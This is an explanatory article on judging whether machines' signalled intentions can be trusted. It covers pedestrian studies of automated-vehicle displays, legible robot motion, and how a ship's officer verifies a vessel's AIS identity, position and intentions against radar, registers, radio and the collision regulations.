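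Nobody stepped in front of the moving car, but only four or five people can have faced that version of the failure, because the researchers alternated between the two versions. If 36% of people would step out, as in Leeds, there would still be about an 11% to 17% chance that nobody in a group of four or five did, so the two results are compatible. The participants also had more time to look, because their car appeared 39 m away at 30 km/h and needed 4.7 seconds to reach them.

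The participants who saw the yellow hand stayed on the pavement even when the car had stopped completely, and they told the experimenter that the hand was the reason, so they can't have been relying on movement alone. The people who saw the green figure and waited anyway can't have been relying only on the display. Both responses fit the rule of crossing only when the display and the movement both indicate that it is safe.

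Ratings of safety, trust in the display and confidence in the car fell sharply in the ninth encounter and recovered in the tenth. Afterwards, seven of the nine said the car had behaved as they expected. Holländer and colleagues see this as a possible sign of overtrust. They also warn that the sample was small and that virtual reality may have affected how people behaved. The tracked area was too small for participants to cross the whole street, and some feared walking into the wall, which might have made them more hesitant than outdoors.

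### Whether failures improve calibration

*Calibrating Pedestrians' Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Faas, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) examined whether showing a car's intention helps people calibrate their trust and cross safely. Trust declined only temporarily after a single malfunction, according to the summary in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* (Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues, 2022). The temporary decline suggests that people noticed the failure, but it doesn't show that their trust came to match how often the display was wrong.

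Hensch and colleagues studied a display that failed much more often. They showed 36 people videos of a car approaching through a car park at 15 km/h. A steady light in the windscreen meant that the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant that it would yield. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.75 after an introduction to the lights. It rose to 5.32 after 18 encounters in which the lights matched the car's movement, then fell to 4.04 after 18 more in which they were wrong six times. Trust moved in the right direction, but we can't tell whether it moved far enough, because no point on the scale corresponds to a display that is right two times in three.

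The study included 19 people aged 23 to 38 and 17 aged 65 to 77. The older group reported more trust overall, averaging 5.17 compared with 4.29 for the younger group. Their ratings of the display's usefulness also fell less after the malfunctions. Hensch and colleagues describe this as a tendency towards overreliance, which worries them because older pedestrians take longer to react and move.

The data don't fully support that. The decline in trust itself did not differ significantly between the age groups, and the results cover only what people reported. Participants also pressed a key when they would no longer cross, but the paper doesn't analyse those decisions. The malfunctions also differed from the one in Leeds. In one version, the car showed the yielding light but drove straight past without entering the pedestrian's path. In the more dangerous version, the car turned into the pedestrian's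 path while showing only the steady light. The study therefore didn't test what an older person would do if a car signalled that it was yielding and then drove at them.

### Do pedestrians follow the display or the car?

Before the Leeds experiment, several studies had suggested that pedestrians decide mainly from a car's speed and distance and use a display only when these are ambiguous. Other studies had found that displays affect when people cross. Eisele (2025), in *Effects of Novel eHMIs on Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*, calls it a key point of contention whether automated vehicles should have new displays at all. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) uses eye tracking to study how displays interfere with pedestrians' behaviour on streets with several lanes. The Leeds road had only one lane and one car. On a wider road, a true display on the nearest car is not evidence of what a car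 in the next lane will do, and a pedestrian looking at the display may not be looking at that other car.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from experiments in which the display and the machine's movement never conflict, because these can't show which one people relied on. In the 207 encounters without a malfunction, Holländer's participants always did what the display indicated, but they could have made the same choices by watching the car.

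Whether people rely on a car's display or its movement also depends on when they decide to cross. When the car is 38 m away and has only just begun to brake, its movement reveals little, so anyone who crosses then has to rely on the display. Two seconds later, the same person can rely mainly on movement. Two studies of the same people could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one encouraged them to cross early and the other gave them time to wait.

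Averages also hide differences between people. In Leeds, about two thirds stayed off the road despite the lit band, which suggests that most pedestrians checked the movement or were at least cautious. But the remaining third matters more for road safety, and that proportion may change with circumstances. *Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Time Pressure, and Repeated Exposure on Crossing Decisions* (Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio, 2022) found that other pedestrians' behaviour and repeated exposure affected how people crossed, but that a timer meant to create time pressure did not.

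Instructions are another likely cause. Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe (2021) argue that pedestrians may not recognise what a car intends from its display alone, and that explaining the display's rationale helps them predict what the car will do. The Leeds participants were given such an explanation, but most people on a street won't be. Kaleefathullah and colleagues also brightened their light band because people in pilot tests sometimes missed it. Pedestrians may therefore rely on displays less at first than the experiment suggests, and more as the displays become familiar.

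A better test would vary both the car's distance and the delay between the display and the braking, using participants who had received no explanation. It would also need many participants, because someone who has experienced one failure will be on guard for the next. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest methods that respond to where a person is looking, which could show whether people who step out have looked at the car's movement.

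Field studies show how people react on a real road, but they can't easily fill this gap, because no responsible researcher would have a real car signal that it was yielding and then drive at someone. In *On face value*, for example, Large, Harvey and colleagues filmed 520 pedestrians around a car that only appeared to be driverless, and compared three displays with no display.

### Legible and predictable motion

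Designers can also make the movement itself easier to interpret. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. Motion is legible if it lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

When a robot arm reaches for the right-hand cup of two that stand close together, the most direct path is predictable, but for much of the way it looks almost the same as a path to the left-hand cup. If the arm swings out to the right first, an observer can identify the goal sooner, but someone who already knew the goal would wonder why the arm was taking a detour. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues supported their claim that moving predictably can conflict with revealing the goal early.

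Their measure of legibility is a weighted average of the probability that an observer gives to the true goal as the movement unfolds:

legibility = sum of [weight at each moment × P(true goal, given the movement so far)] ÷ sum of the weights

The weights decline from start to end because an early correct guess is more useful than a late one. In an invented example, four moments have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. An observer watching the direct path gives the right-hand cup probabilities of 50%, 55%, 65% and 90% at those moments, so the path's legibility is 0.59. With the curved path, the probabilities are 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%, and the legibility is 0.73. The observer is nearly sure of the goal by the end in both cases, but learns it much earlier from the curved path.

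To calculate those probabilities, Dragan and colleagues assume that observers expect a robot to move efficiently, where efficiency means a low cost, such as a short and smooth path. For each possible goal, the model works out how much of a detour the movement so far would be:

detour = cost so far + lowest cost of reaching the goal from here − lowest cost of reaching it from the start

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal is then proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the likelihood, e^(−detour). Swinging to the right is a much smaller detour on the way to the right-hand cup than on the way to the left-hand cup, so it favours the right-hand cup. Predictability is higher when the whole path has a lower cost, and calculating it requires no comparison between goals.

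By the same reasoning, braking is good evidence that a car is yielding, because a car that is going to drive on would lose time by braking. Early braking makes the intention especially clear. In Leeds, the cars that began to brake at 43 m braked more gently than those that began at 33 m. But they started about three quarters of a second earlier, and for the first three seconds of their braking they were travelling more slowly than the late brakers at the same moment. A car could make its intention clearer still by braking harder than necessary at first and then rolling gently to a stop. A passenger who already knew that the car was going to stop might find this strange, just as the observer might with the arm's detour.

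The model considers only the goals on the observer's list. A car may be braking for a cyclist, a junction or someone else on foot, and a pedestrian who hasn't thought of these possibilities will conclude too quickly that the car is yielding to them. External displays have a similar problem. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a display might light up for a different pedestrian. A designer could also use the model to make a machine's movement misleading.

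Even so, braking, unlike any display, makes the situation safer as well as giving information. A car that has slowed from 48 to 24 km/h needs only about a quarter of the distance to stop, and a pedestrian who misunderstands why it slowed is less likely to be killed.

Light signals and movement work best when they agree. *Promoting trust in HAVs of following manual drivers* applies this to people driving behind a highly automated vehicle as it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping after a fault. They also need a suitable combination of the vehicle's light signals and driving behaviour.

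### The order of checks

A pedestrian should look at a vehicle's distance and speed before reading its display. The Estonian Traffic Act, which *Interpreting externally expressed intentions* (2021) quotes, sets out a similar order for ordinary traffic. Pedestrians must consider the distance and speed of approaching vehicles before stepping onto the road, give drivers a chance to slow down or stop, and make sure the driver has noticed them.

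A pedestrian should first check the car's distance and speed, because these may make the display irrelevant. Someone who needs three seconds to cross a lane and wants a two-second margin can cross safely if a car travelling at 48 km/h is at least 67 m away, whether or not it yields. If the car is closer, the pedestrian should read the display. If the display indicates that the car will drive on, they should wait, even if the car seems to be slowing, because waiting does them little harm.

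If the display indicates that the car is yielding, the pedestrian should treat this as a prediction that the car will slow noticeably within about two seconds, and check that it does before stepping out. The car should have stopped, or be moving slowly enough to stop easily before reaching them. A slight loss of speed isn't enough, because the car may be slowing for some other reason. If the car hasn't slowed, they should disregard the display and wait.

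Before crossing, pedestrians should check any other lanes in the same way, and they should keep watching the car as they cross. Some of the people who stepped out in Leeds got back in time because they were still watching it. The same order works for other machines, but checking the movement takes much longer for some than for others. A slow warehouse robot can stop almost at once, whereas a large ship may take minutes to show clearly that it is turning.

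## Verifying an unknown vessel's identity and position

While the officer waits to see whether the other ship turns, she can check its identity and position. AIS shows a claimed name and position next to the echo on her radar. In this invented example, the label describes a cargo ship 120 m long, with the same name as in the text message. The match proves little, because anyone could have read the name off AIS before writing the text, or transmitted both the AIS signal and the text.

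### Why AIS is weak evidence

*AIS Cybersecurity* (Levy, Gudess and Hendler, 2026), a preprint survey, describes AIS messages as self-reported and unauthenticated. A ship's transponder broadcasts the position from the ship's own satellite receiver, and nothing in a message shows that it came from the ship it names.

Kessler and Zorri, in *AIS Spoofing*, trace the weak security of AIS to its design in the 1990s, when security was a low priority even for safety equipment. The protocol does not check whether a position is possible, prove who sent it, protect it against alteration or record when it was sent. They show a chart display of the Florida coast in April 2024 with about a dozen ships. Two of these are replays of tracks from 2021, but nothing on the chart shows this. Each AIS message carries a checksum, but it only catches transmission errors, and someone who composes a false message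 can compute a correct checksum for it.

*Assessment of Possible Misidentification of AIS Transponders within AIS Data* (Banyś, Gucma and Fowdur, 2024) points out that officers may use AIS to help them keep a lookout by eye and radar, but must not rely on it alone. BIMCO's shipping industry guidance, *Safe Management of Vessel Transit through the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), also advises crews not to base collision avoidance only on AIS or VHF radio.

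### False, silent and invented ships

An AIS display can mislead in at least five ways, and they look different once the officer compares the display with her radar.

| What has happened | What AIS shows | What radar shows |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | A ship under the wrong name or number | A ship at the reported position |
| False position | A ship where it is not | Nothing at the reported position, and an unlabelled echo elsewhere |
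| Silence | Nothing | An unlabelled echo |
| Invented ship | A plausible ship | Nothing at the reported position |
| Honest ship misled by interference | Jumps, circles, straight lines or no position, often for several ships at once | Ships moving normally, away from their reported positions |

A false identity can arise by accident. Banyś and colleagues counted 1,063,087 different Maritime Mobile Service Identities (MMSIs), the nine-digit numbers that identify a ship's radio, in a year of worldwide AIS data from 2019. By November 2023, only about 750,000 ships had an officially assigned MMSI. They suggest that close to 30% of the numbers in their data could be erroneous or made up. This doesn't mean that 30% of ships sail under false numbers, because the two totals are four years apart, a ship that changes flag may use two numbers in a year, and a single corrupted message can add a number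 to the count.

A false position is more often deliberate. In October 2025, satellite images showed the 283 m gas tanker CCH GAS alongside a sanctioned ship off Malaysia while its AIS placed it elsewhere in Malaysian waters, according to gCaptain, a shipping news site. From mid-November to late December, images repeatedly showed it at anchor south of Hong Kong, hundreds of kilometres from its broadcast position. The analysis comes from SynMax, which sells such detections. Another vendor, Windward, reported a similar case in September 2026. MarineLink's *Windward Maritime Report* (2026) describes a Chinese research vessel that stayed in the Bashi Channel, north of the Philippines, while its AIS placed it elsewhere.

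A ship's failure to broadcast on the Automatic Identification System (AIS) is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Warships and many small craft need not broadcast at all. Insurance Journal's *Ships' Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) reports that captains near Hormuz have switched off their transponders so that hostile forces cannot use them for targeting. According to the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which monitors threats to shipping in the region, a "notable portion" of ships crossed with AIS off in July 2026. Gaps are common elsewhere too. Pole Star Defense, a tracking company, counted 266,119 of them between January and May 2026 in an analysis of about 102,000 ships, according to ExecutiveBiz. That is an average of two or three per ship, and only about one in eight lasted more than a week.

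Analysts have found fake vessel tracks mostly in archived data. In February 2021, AIS showed nine Swedish naval vessels apparently on manoeuvres south of Karlskrona, but the Swedish Navy confirmed that the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* explains how analysts found a pattern in the details of these messages and searched a global database for it. They found the same pattern in parts of the tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels between August 2020 and July 2021.

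The analysts compared the tracks of 15 of these vessels, from seven countries, with satellite images taken at the same time. The images showed no ship wherever a track had the suspicious pattern, but did show one wherever the same vessels' tracks looked normal. One image clearly shows two fishing trawlers, 35 m and 27 m long, but no trace of the 100 m American survey ship that AIS had placed nearby. The 15 cases are convincing because the images confirmed the normal tracks as well as contradicting the suspicious ones. The rest are only suspected, mostly because no satellite passed at the right moment.

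An officer at sea might never have seen these warships on her display, because only shore stations picked up the false tracks. A receiver in Gdynia reported one position near Kiel, more than 300 miles away and far beyond normal range. Global Fishing Watch doesn't know how the tracks entered the data. In an earlier case, someone running simulated sailing races had uploaded invented yachts to a public AIS site without transmitting anything by radio. The officer should therefore distinguish what her own receiver picks up from what a tracking website shows. But false targets also appear on ships' own displays. BIMCO warns that attackers near Hormuz have placed fake AIS echoes close to a ship's course to make it turn or change speed.

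### Honest ships with wrong positions

Ships can also broadcast false positions in good faith. Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported by radio that they had lost GPS. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes position jumps in the AIS tracks of at least seven vessels. One large container ship's reported speed briefly passed 100 knots, and a tanker's passed 30. Another vessel's AIS stopped for nearly an hour. The weather was clear, the largest jumps lasted only minutes and every ship reached port safely.

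Aircraft and fixed reference stations on shore recorded anomalies within the same hour, so the evidence doesn't depend on the ships' reports. The US Coast Guard and its partners identified a GPS test as the likely cause. Haley and Goward think it was a scheduled test at a nearby military sea range, though they say the data aren't enough to be sure.

The two main forms of interference are jamming, which blocks the satellite signal, and spoofing, which replaces it with a false one. According to BIMCO's guidance, a jammed receiver usually loses its position and raises an alarm, whereas a spoofed one may show a normal number of satellites and a plausible position with no alarm. The UK Hydrographic Office (2025) cautions that slight distortion from jamming can resemble spoofing. The jumps in California also looked like spoofing, but a test probably caused them, so the form of an error is weak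 evidence of anyone's intentions.

The number of ships affected is a better clue to why a reported position is wrong. Unrelated ships are unlikely to start falsifying their positions in the same minute, so simultaneous errors suggest interference. If one ship reports wrong positions for weeks while nearby ships report correct ones, the cause is probably on board.

Interference is now routine in some waters. An expert told a British parliamentary hearing that 970 ships a day were jammed in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). That figure presumably includes ships waiting nearby, because recent counts of ships crossing the strait are in the tens. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) explains that misled ships spread the problem by rebroadcasting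 their wrong positions to others.

### Listing the claims

The officer first writes down each claim separately, because each needs different evidence. AIS gives her the ship's name, MMSI, IMO number (a seven-digit number that stays with a hull for life), flag, type, dimensions, position, course and speed. The text message adds that the ship is crewless, has detected her ship and will pass astern.

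She can immediately compare some of these with each other. The first three digits of an MMSI identify a country, usually the one whose flag the ship flies. Kessler and Zorri note that the two can differ, so a mismatch is only a reason to ask. She can check an IMO number by multiplying its first six digits by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 respectively and adding the results. The last digit of the total should equal the seventh digit of the IMO number. For CCH GAS, whose number is 9307205, the total is 115 and the seventh digit is 5. This check catches most typing errors and nine in ten numbers invented at random, but a forger can copy a real number.

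If the text came over AIS, the type of transponder can also be informative. Many small craft carry a cheaper version, called Class B, which can receive safety messages but not send them, according to Levy and colleagues. A text from a target that presents itself as Class B is therefore suspicious. A missing name is no cause for suspicion, at least for the first few minutes, because transponders repeat a ship's name and dimensions only every six minutes, even though they report a moving ship's position every few seconds.

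Consistency between these entries shows that whoever configured the transponder was careful, but it is no evidence that the entries describe the ship on her radar.

### Comparing the position with radar and sight

The officer should check her own position before she judges the other ship. Radar measures distance and direction from her ship, while AIS gives latitude and longitude, so her equipment needs her position to show both on one chart. If her own receiver is wrong, every AIS label may be off to the same side of its echo. If interference has shifted every ship's reported position, including hers, by the same amount, the labels and echoes will agree, but the coastline on her radar won't match the chart. The UK Hydrographic Office recommends overlaying radar on the chart, along with taking manual fixes on known objects, comparing charted and measured depth, and using dead reckoning, which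 estimates the present position from course and speed.

Katsilieris, Braca and Coraluppi (2013), in *Detection of malicious AIS position spoofing by exploiting radar information*, treat the comparison between AIS and radar as a hypothesis test. The starting hypothesis is that the AIS data are trustworthy, and the alternative is that someone has falsified them. A simple version uses one pair of positions and asks how large the gap between them is compared with the usual errors:

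squared normalised distance = gap² ÷ (radar error² + AIS error²)

Suppose that radar has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 50 m both east–west and north–south, and AIS has an error of 10 m in each direction. If the two positions are 200 m apart, the squared normalised distance is 40,000 ÷ 2,600, or 15.4. If the errors are independent and follow the normal bell curve, the chance that an honest report would give a larger value is e raised to minus half the squared normalised distance, which is e^(−7.7), or about 5 in 10,000.

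The figure of 5 in 10,000 is the probability of such a gap if the ship is honest, not the probability that the ship is honest. A likelihood ratio compares it with the probability of such a gap if the position is false, which is also small because false positions are rarely as close as 200 m. If false positions were spread evenly over a square 10 km across, one would be even less likely than an honest position to land at that exact spot, and the likelihood ratio would be nearly 3 to 1 in favour of honesty.

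The officer also has to choose how large a gap should make her suspicious. A common statistical convention is to flag any gap that an honest ship would produce less than 5% of the time, which with these errors means any gap over about 125 m. BIMCO advises delaying entry to the strait when more than 60 targets are visible within 12 nautical miles. Among 60 honest ships, the test would flag three on average each time she ran it, and at least one 95% of the time.

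The problem is worse when false positions are rare. Suppose that 10 ships in 1,000 report a false position and the test catches all of them. It will also flag about 50 of the 990 ships that report their true position, so five out of six flags are false alarms.

A stricter test that flags only one honest ship in 1,000 would allow gaps of up to about 190 m. If a ship's reported position is 200 m off, this test catches the error about 60% of the time, compared with 95% for the looser test. The stricter test still seems better for detecting deliberate falsification, because a ship like CCH GAS reports a position many kilometres from its real one. Small errors matter for avoiding collisions, but the officer should be using the radar position for that anyway.

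Katsilieris and colleagues propose a sequential test, which adds up the evidence from successive measurements until it is strong enough to decide either way. Because nobody knows in advance how large a falsification will be, a generalised version of the test uses the size that best fits the measurements. They compared their method with an ideal one on real and simulated data.

Repeating the comparison reduces only random errors, and even an honest ship can show a constant gap between its AIS and radar positions. AIS reports the position of the satellite antenna, which on a 283 m tanker may be more than 200 m from the part of the hull that returns the strongest radar echo. The transponder also sends the antenna's location on the ship, so receivers can correct for this if someone entered it properly. Timing causes another gap, because a ship at just under 14 knots reports every ten seconds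 and covers about 70 m between reports. The officer's equipment therefore has to adjust both positions to the same moment before comparing them.

A radar echo that closely matches the AIS report shows that something solid is near the reported position. After several minutes of tracking, radar can also confirm course and speed. It can't show the object's name or who is transmitting. If there is no echo, the AIS target may be false, but radar can also miss a real vessel because of rain, waves or a small hull.

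### Comparing size and type with what is visible

Size is harder to fake than a name, but at night the officer may not be able to measure it. A radar beam one degree wide spreads to about 190 m at six nautical miles, so a trawler and a cargo ship can give echoes of similar width. She can use the ship's lights as a rough check on its length, because ships of 50 m or more must show two white masthead lights, one behind the other, while shorter ones need only one. Since this ship is crossing from her port side, she should also see the green light on its starboard side.

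By day, or with a good night camera, an observer can compare the vessel's hull with its reported type and length. A clear mismatch is strong evidence of a false identity or a badly configured transponder. A match only narrows the possibilities, because shipyards build many near-identical ships. If the owner has repainted the name on the hull, it is no more reliable than the broadcast name.

Another check is the vessel's behaviour. Kessler and Zorri point out that a real ship's speed and heading vary slightly all the time, so a track with a perfectly constant speed is suspicious. But a careful forger can add small variations, so they don't prove that a track is real.

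### Checking registers and past tracks

A ship register can show that a vessel with this name and number exists, how long it is and who owns it, but not whether it is the vessel on the radar. Kessler and Zorri describe identity laundering, in which a ship with a suspicious past takes the identity of a clean one, so that a search returns a clean record.

Some vessels claim fictitious flags. Malawi has no legitimate ship register, yet it discovered 24 sanctioned vessels claiming its flag, gCaptain reports. Windward identified 22 fraudulent registers and 275 tankers broadcasting their flags on international voyages in the second quarter of 2026, according to PortNews. About 90% of the tankers using these registers were under Western sanctions. An officer who finds such a flag learns something about the ship's owner and perhaps its maintenance, but much less about whether it will pass astern.

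Past tracks can expose a borrowed identity. The survey ship missing from the satellite image appeared to enter the Baltic on 23 September 2020, but an apparently genuine position put it near Virginia four days later, too soon for any ship to have made the crossing. Banyś and colleagues apply the same principle by calculating the speed a ship would need to get from one reported position to the next. They also note that this check can fail. If receivers pick up a ship in Lima and another in Valparaíso only once each in a fortnight, a mix-up of their identity numbers could make it look as if one ship had sailed between the two ports at a reasonable speed.

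Tracking databases can be wrong on a much larger scale. PortNews reports that, according to Windward's analysis, 393 (61%) of the 642 transits through Hormuz that AIS data recorded in August 2026 never happened. Jamming had corrupted the ships' positions, making them appear to cross. Windward also found that independently measured traffic was only 1.2% lower during jamming than in quiet periods. It counted 1.24 million false meetings between ships in the second quarter.

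Windward has a commercial interest in this result. It concludes in its report on the second quarter that verifying traffic through the strait requires independent detection instead of broadcast data, and independent detection is part of what it sells. However, *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reported in March that MarineTraffic, a rival tracking platform, had seen the same type of error, with interference making ships appear to sail in straight lines towards the strait.

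The size of the error is harder to confirm. Taking out the false transits leaves 249, or about 8 a day, compared with 21 a day in the raw data. S&P Global's *Hormuz transits fall to 16 ships on Aug. 11* (2026) gives 17 ships on 10 August and 16 the next day. S&P Global's *Strait of Hormuz traffic hits record low of one ship* (2026) gives eight on 15 August and one the next day. All four counts are below the raw average, as they should be if Windward is right. But both reports were about unusually low traffic, so these four days may not be typical of the month. S&P also counted at least one ship sailing without a visible signal, which an AIS log would miss.

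AIS logs can omit much of the real traffic. According to JMIC (2026), tracking data in late September showed only single-digit numbers of ships in each direction, while US naval data averaged about 30 transits a day. The Maritime Executive's *Hormuz Transits Fall to Lowest Level in Two Months as Attacks Increase* also warns that ships crossing without AIS make exact counts difficult. Windward's 61% remains one company's estimate, but logs of the strait can include ships that never crossed and omit ships that did, so nobody should treat them as proof of whether a particular ship made the voyage.

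### Asking the ship and the shore

The officer can call the ship by VHF radio and ask for its name, number, last port and intentions. Contradictory answers would be useful evidence, but correct ones would show only that the speaker knows what AIS and the registers already contain. Anyone can transmit on VHF, as on AIS, so the speaker might be on another vessel or ashore.

JMIC (2026) reports that a tanker leaving the Gulf in August 2026 turned back towards Dubai after someone claiming to speak for the Sepah Navy, part of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, made threats over VHF. The crew also reported a distant explosion. They could decide that going on was too dangerous without authenticating the voice.

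An officer can check whether the voice on the radio is connected to the ship she sees by asking the ship to flash a light in a particular pattern. If it does, whoever is on the radio has some control over, or contact with, that ship. Asking for a small turn would test the same thing, but it could be dangerous while the ships are crossing. The National reports growing interest in training seafarers to signal by flashing light in Morse code, partly because satellite services have become less dependable. A crewless ship may not be equipped to respond, so a missing flash is weaker evidence against a connection than a correct flash is for one.

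Shore services can have information that a single ship lacks. A vessel traffic service may have its own radar, several AIS receivers and reports from other crews. In California, seven calls to the same traffic service showed that more than one ship had the problem. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from the British naval office that receives reports from merchant ships, combines AIS with information on ships that sail without it. Authorities may also know about an interference test in advance. The US Coast Guard publishes a monthly schedule of GPS tests, though Haley and Goward suspect that many mariners hadn't seen January's.

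A shore station can confirm that its radar shows the same echo, or that the named ship is due in the area. However, the station may only be repeating the same AIS data, so the officer should ask how it knows. Satellite images can settle a question of position, but they usually arrive too late for someone with ten minutes to decide. This delay also helps a forger because, as Kessler and Zorri note, a crude false track that analysts would expose within days may still cause enough confusion at the time.

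### Recording what stays unverified

This order suits a crossing because radar and sight give the quickest evidence on the claims that matter most for avoiding a collision. If time runs short, the officer can skip the register, but she should still record what she has not checked. Her notes might look like this, again with invented details.

| Claim | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Echo 60 m from the reported position, a gap that honest errors would exceed half the time | Supported |
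| Course and speed | Five minutes of radar tracking agree with AIS | Supported |
| Cargo ship, 120 m long | Two masthead lights, so probably at least 50 m | Consistent |
| Name, number and flag | Matching entry in a register | Ship exists, but not tied to this hull |
| This ship sent the text | No reply by radio | Unverified |
| It has no crew | None | Unverified |
| It will pass astern | No turn yet | Unverified |

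Separating "consistent" from "supported" keeps the next officer on watch from mistaking a guess for a fact. The notes also show her what she still needs to find out. She doesn't need the ship's true name to avoid a collision, but she can't rely on the text until she knows it came from this ship.

In its guidance, BIMCO asks mariners who suspect interference to report the time, their estimated position, the duration and the sensors affected, and to keep screenshots and alarm logs. Investigators can later use these records to see whether other ships had the same problem.

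### What a signature would add

Cryptography could let receivers verify who sent an AIS message. Levy and colleagues sort the remedies for AIS into several layers, including cryptographic protection of the protocol itself. In a public-key scheme, each transponder would use a secret private key to sign each message, and receivers would check the signature with the matching public key. Nobody could produce a valid signature without the private key, and changing even one bit of the message would make the check fail. This would prevent a third party from sending a text under the ship's name or inventing a track for somebody else's warship.

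One obstacle to signing AIS reports is the size of the signature. A standard position report has 168 bits, while a common modern signature has 512, so adding one to every report would multiply the load on radio channels that are already crowded in busy waters. A single signature could cover several reports, but receivers would have to wait before checking any of them. The VHF Data Exchange System has more capacity, though ships would need new equipment to use it.

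Managing the keys would probably be harder than computing the signatures. Each of the roughly 750,000 ships with an assigned MMSI would need an authority to certify that its public key belongs to it. The authority would have to replace the certificate when the ship changes flag and cancel it when the key leaks or the transponder goes missing. Ships far from shore would need an up-to-date list of cancelled certificates. If 1% of certificates changed each month (an invented rate), there would be 7,500 monthly updates. Governments would also have to agree on whose certificates to accept. A careless or corrupt register could issue a valid certificate for a false identity, and the decision to exclude such registers would be both political and technical.

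During the long changeover to signed messages, most unsigned messages would come from honest crews with old equipment. Even afterwards, an officer couldn't hide unsigned targets on her display, because an unsigned ship can still collide with hers.

A valid signature also wouldn't show that the message is true. It proves that someone used a particular key, and a thief could move the transponder holding that key to another ship. Unless the signed message includes the time, someone could record it and replay it later. The time often comes from satellites, and BIMCO lists an unexpected change in satellite time as a sign of spoofing. Most importantly, CCH GAS could have signed every false position it broadcast, and so could the container ship off California whose reported speed passed 100 knots.

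## Judging what an autonomous ship will do next

Suppose a shore station has confirmed that the other vessel is a 120 m autonomous cargo ship and that it sent the text. The officer still doesn't know whether it will pass astern, and she can't find out from a register or a signature. She can only predict its next manoeuvre from the collision regulations, its signals and the way it moves.

### What the collision regulations already predict

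The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) apply to ships with or without crews. Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation*, summarise the duties of powered ships that risk colliding. A give-way ship must keep clear and turn enough for others to notice. A stand-on ship must keep its course and speed. When two ships cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side gives way. An overtaking ship also gives way, and two ships that meet head-on both turn to starboard.

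The autonomous ship is on the officer's port side, so it has to give way and, if possible, avoid crossing ahead of her. If it declares "I will pass astern of you", it is promising only what the regulations already require. "I will pass ahead of you" would be more informative. She should slow down at once if she receives that message, because slowing down does little harm if the message turns out to be false.

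The stand-on ship has to hold course at first. It may manoeuvre once the other ship is clearly not giving way, and it must do so once the other ship can no longer prevent a collision alone.

The regulations also cover evidence. Ships should act early, with changes of course or speed large enough for others to notice by eye or on radar, and should avoid a string of small changes. Officers must not make assumptions from scanty information, especially scanty radar information. An unsupported text message is surely scanty information too, although the drafters did not have text messages in mind.

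Jeong, Chadda and Quattrini Li (2024) point out in *Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in High-traffic Waters* that the collision regulations do not define how large a "readily apparent" change is, or how close to opposite two courses must be for a meeting to count as head-on. Programmers therefore have to choose a number. Krasowski and colleagues mention 5 or 10 degrees as usual limits for head-on meetings. If two courses are 8 degrees from exactly opposite, software with the 10-degree limit will turn the ship to starboard, while software with the 5-degree limit may treat the meeting as a crossing and hold course. The regulations tell an officer who is in doubt to assume that the meeting is head-on, but software with a fixed limit may never flag a meeting as doubtful.

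Krasowski and colleagues tested their model in 4,049 critical scenarios and found no collisions when every ship followed it. Those ships all interpreted the regulations the same way. A crew at sea can't count on such agreement, so it could help if a ship declared how its software has classified the encounter.

### Manoeuvre, signals, voice and routes

A manoeuvre commits a ship more firmly than any message. A loaded ship that has turned 20 degrees to starboard has lost time and needs minutes to undo the turn. In 2022, prototype autonomous ships communicated with the vessels around them only through their manoeuvres, according to Hodne and Skåden's *Automation Transparency For Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Through Conversational User Interfaces*. An officer on another vessel can misread a manoeuvre by assuming the wrong cause. The ship may have reached a bend in its planned route, or be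 avoiding a fishing boat that the officer hasn't seen, and it may turn back a few minutes later.

Whistle signals mostly describe a manoeuvre that has already begun. One short blast means that the ship is altering course to starboard, two mean port, and three mean that its engines are running astern. Another crew can check these claims almost immediately. In a narrow channel, a ship that needs the cooperation of the one ahead to overtake declares its intention with a longer signal and waits for a signal of agreement. The whistle of a 120 m ship carries only about 1.5 nautical miles, which two ships closing at 30 knots cover in three minutes. An officer who doubts what the other ship is doing can give five short blasts, but this helps only if a microphone or a person on that ship picks them up.

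Designers have also proposed new lights that show an autonomous ship's status and intentions. These lights commit the ship to very little and, like the displays on cars, have no universally understood meaning. The regulations forbid any light that other crews could mistake for a required one.

Voice radio lets two crews settle what the regulations leave open, and the ships' voyage data recorders save the conversation. But a radio message can mislead even when each crew knows who the other is. For example, "I will keep clear" does not specify which way the ship will turn. On an autonomous ship, the speaker may also have no direct control of the steering, so a remote operator may describe a plan that the navigation software has since replaced.

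Hodne and Skåden built a prototype that used the language model GPT-3 to answer questions about a ship's status, decisions and future intentions from a written description of its surroundings. They tested it with nine ship officers and traffic controllers, in scenarios that included adaptations of two real accidents. The participants felt that the answers helped them understand the ship's situation. This is encouraging for usability, but fluent answers would give the same feeling even if the ship then did something else. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-3, so fluency is now even weaker evidence that a ship's answers are linked to its steering.

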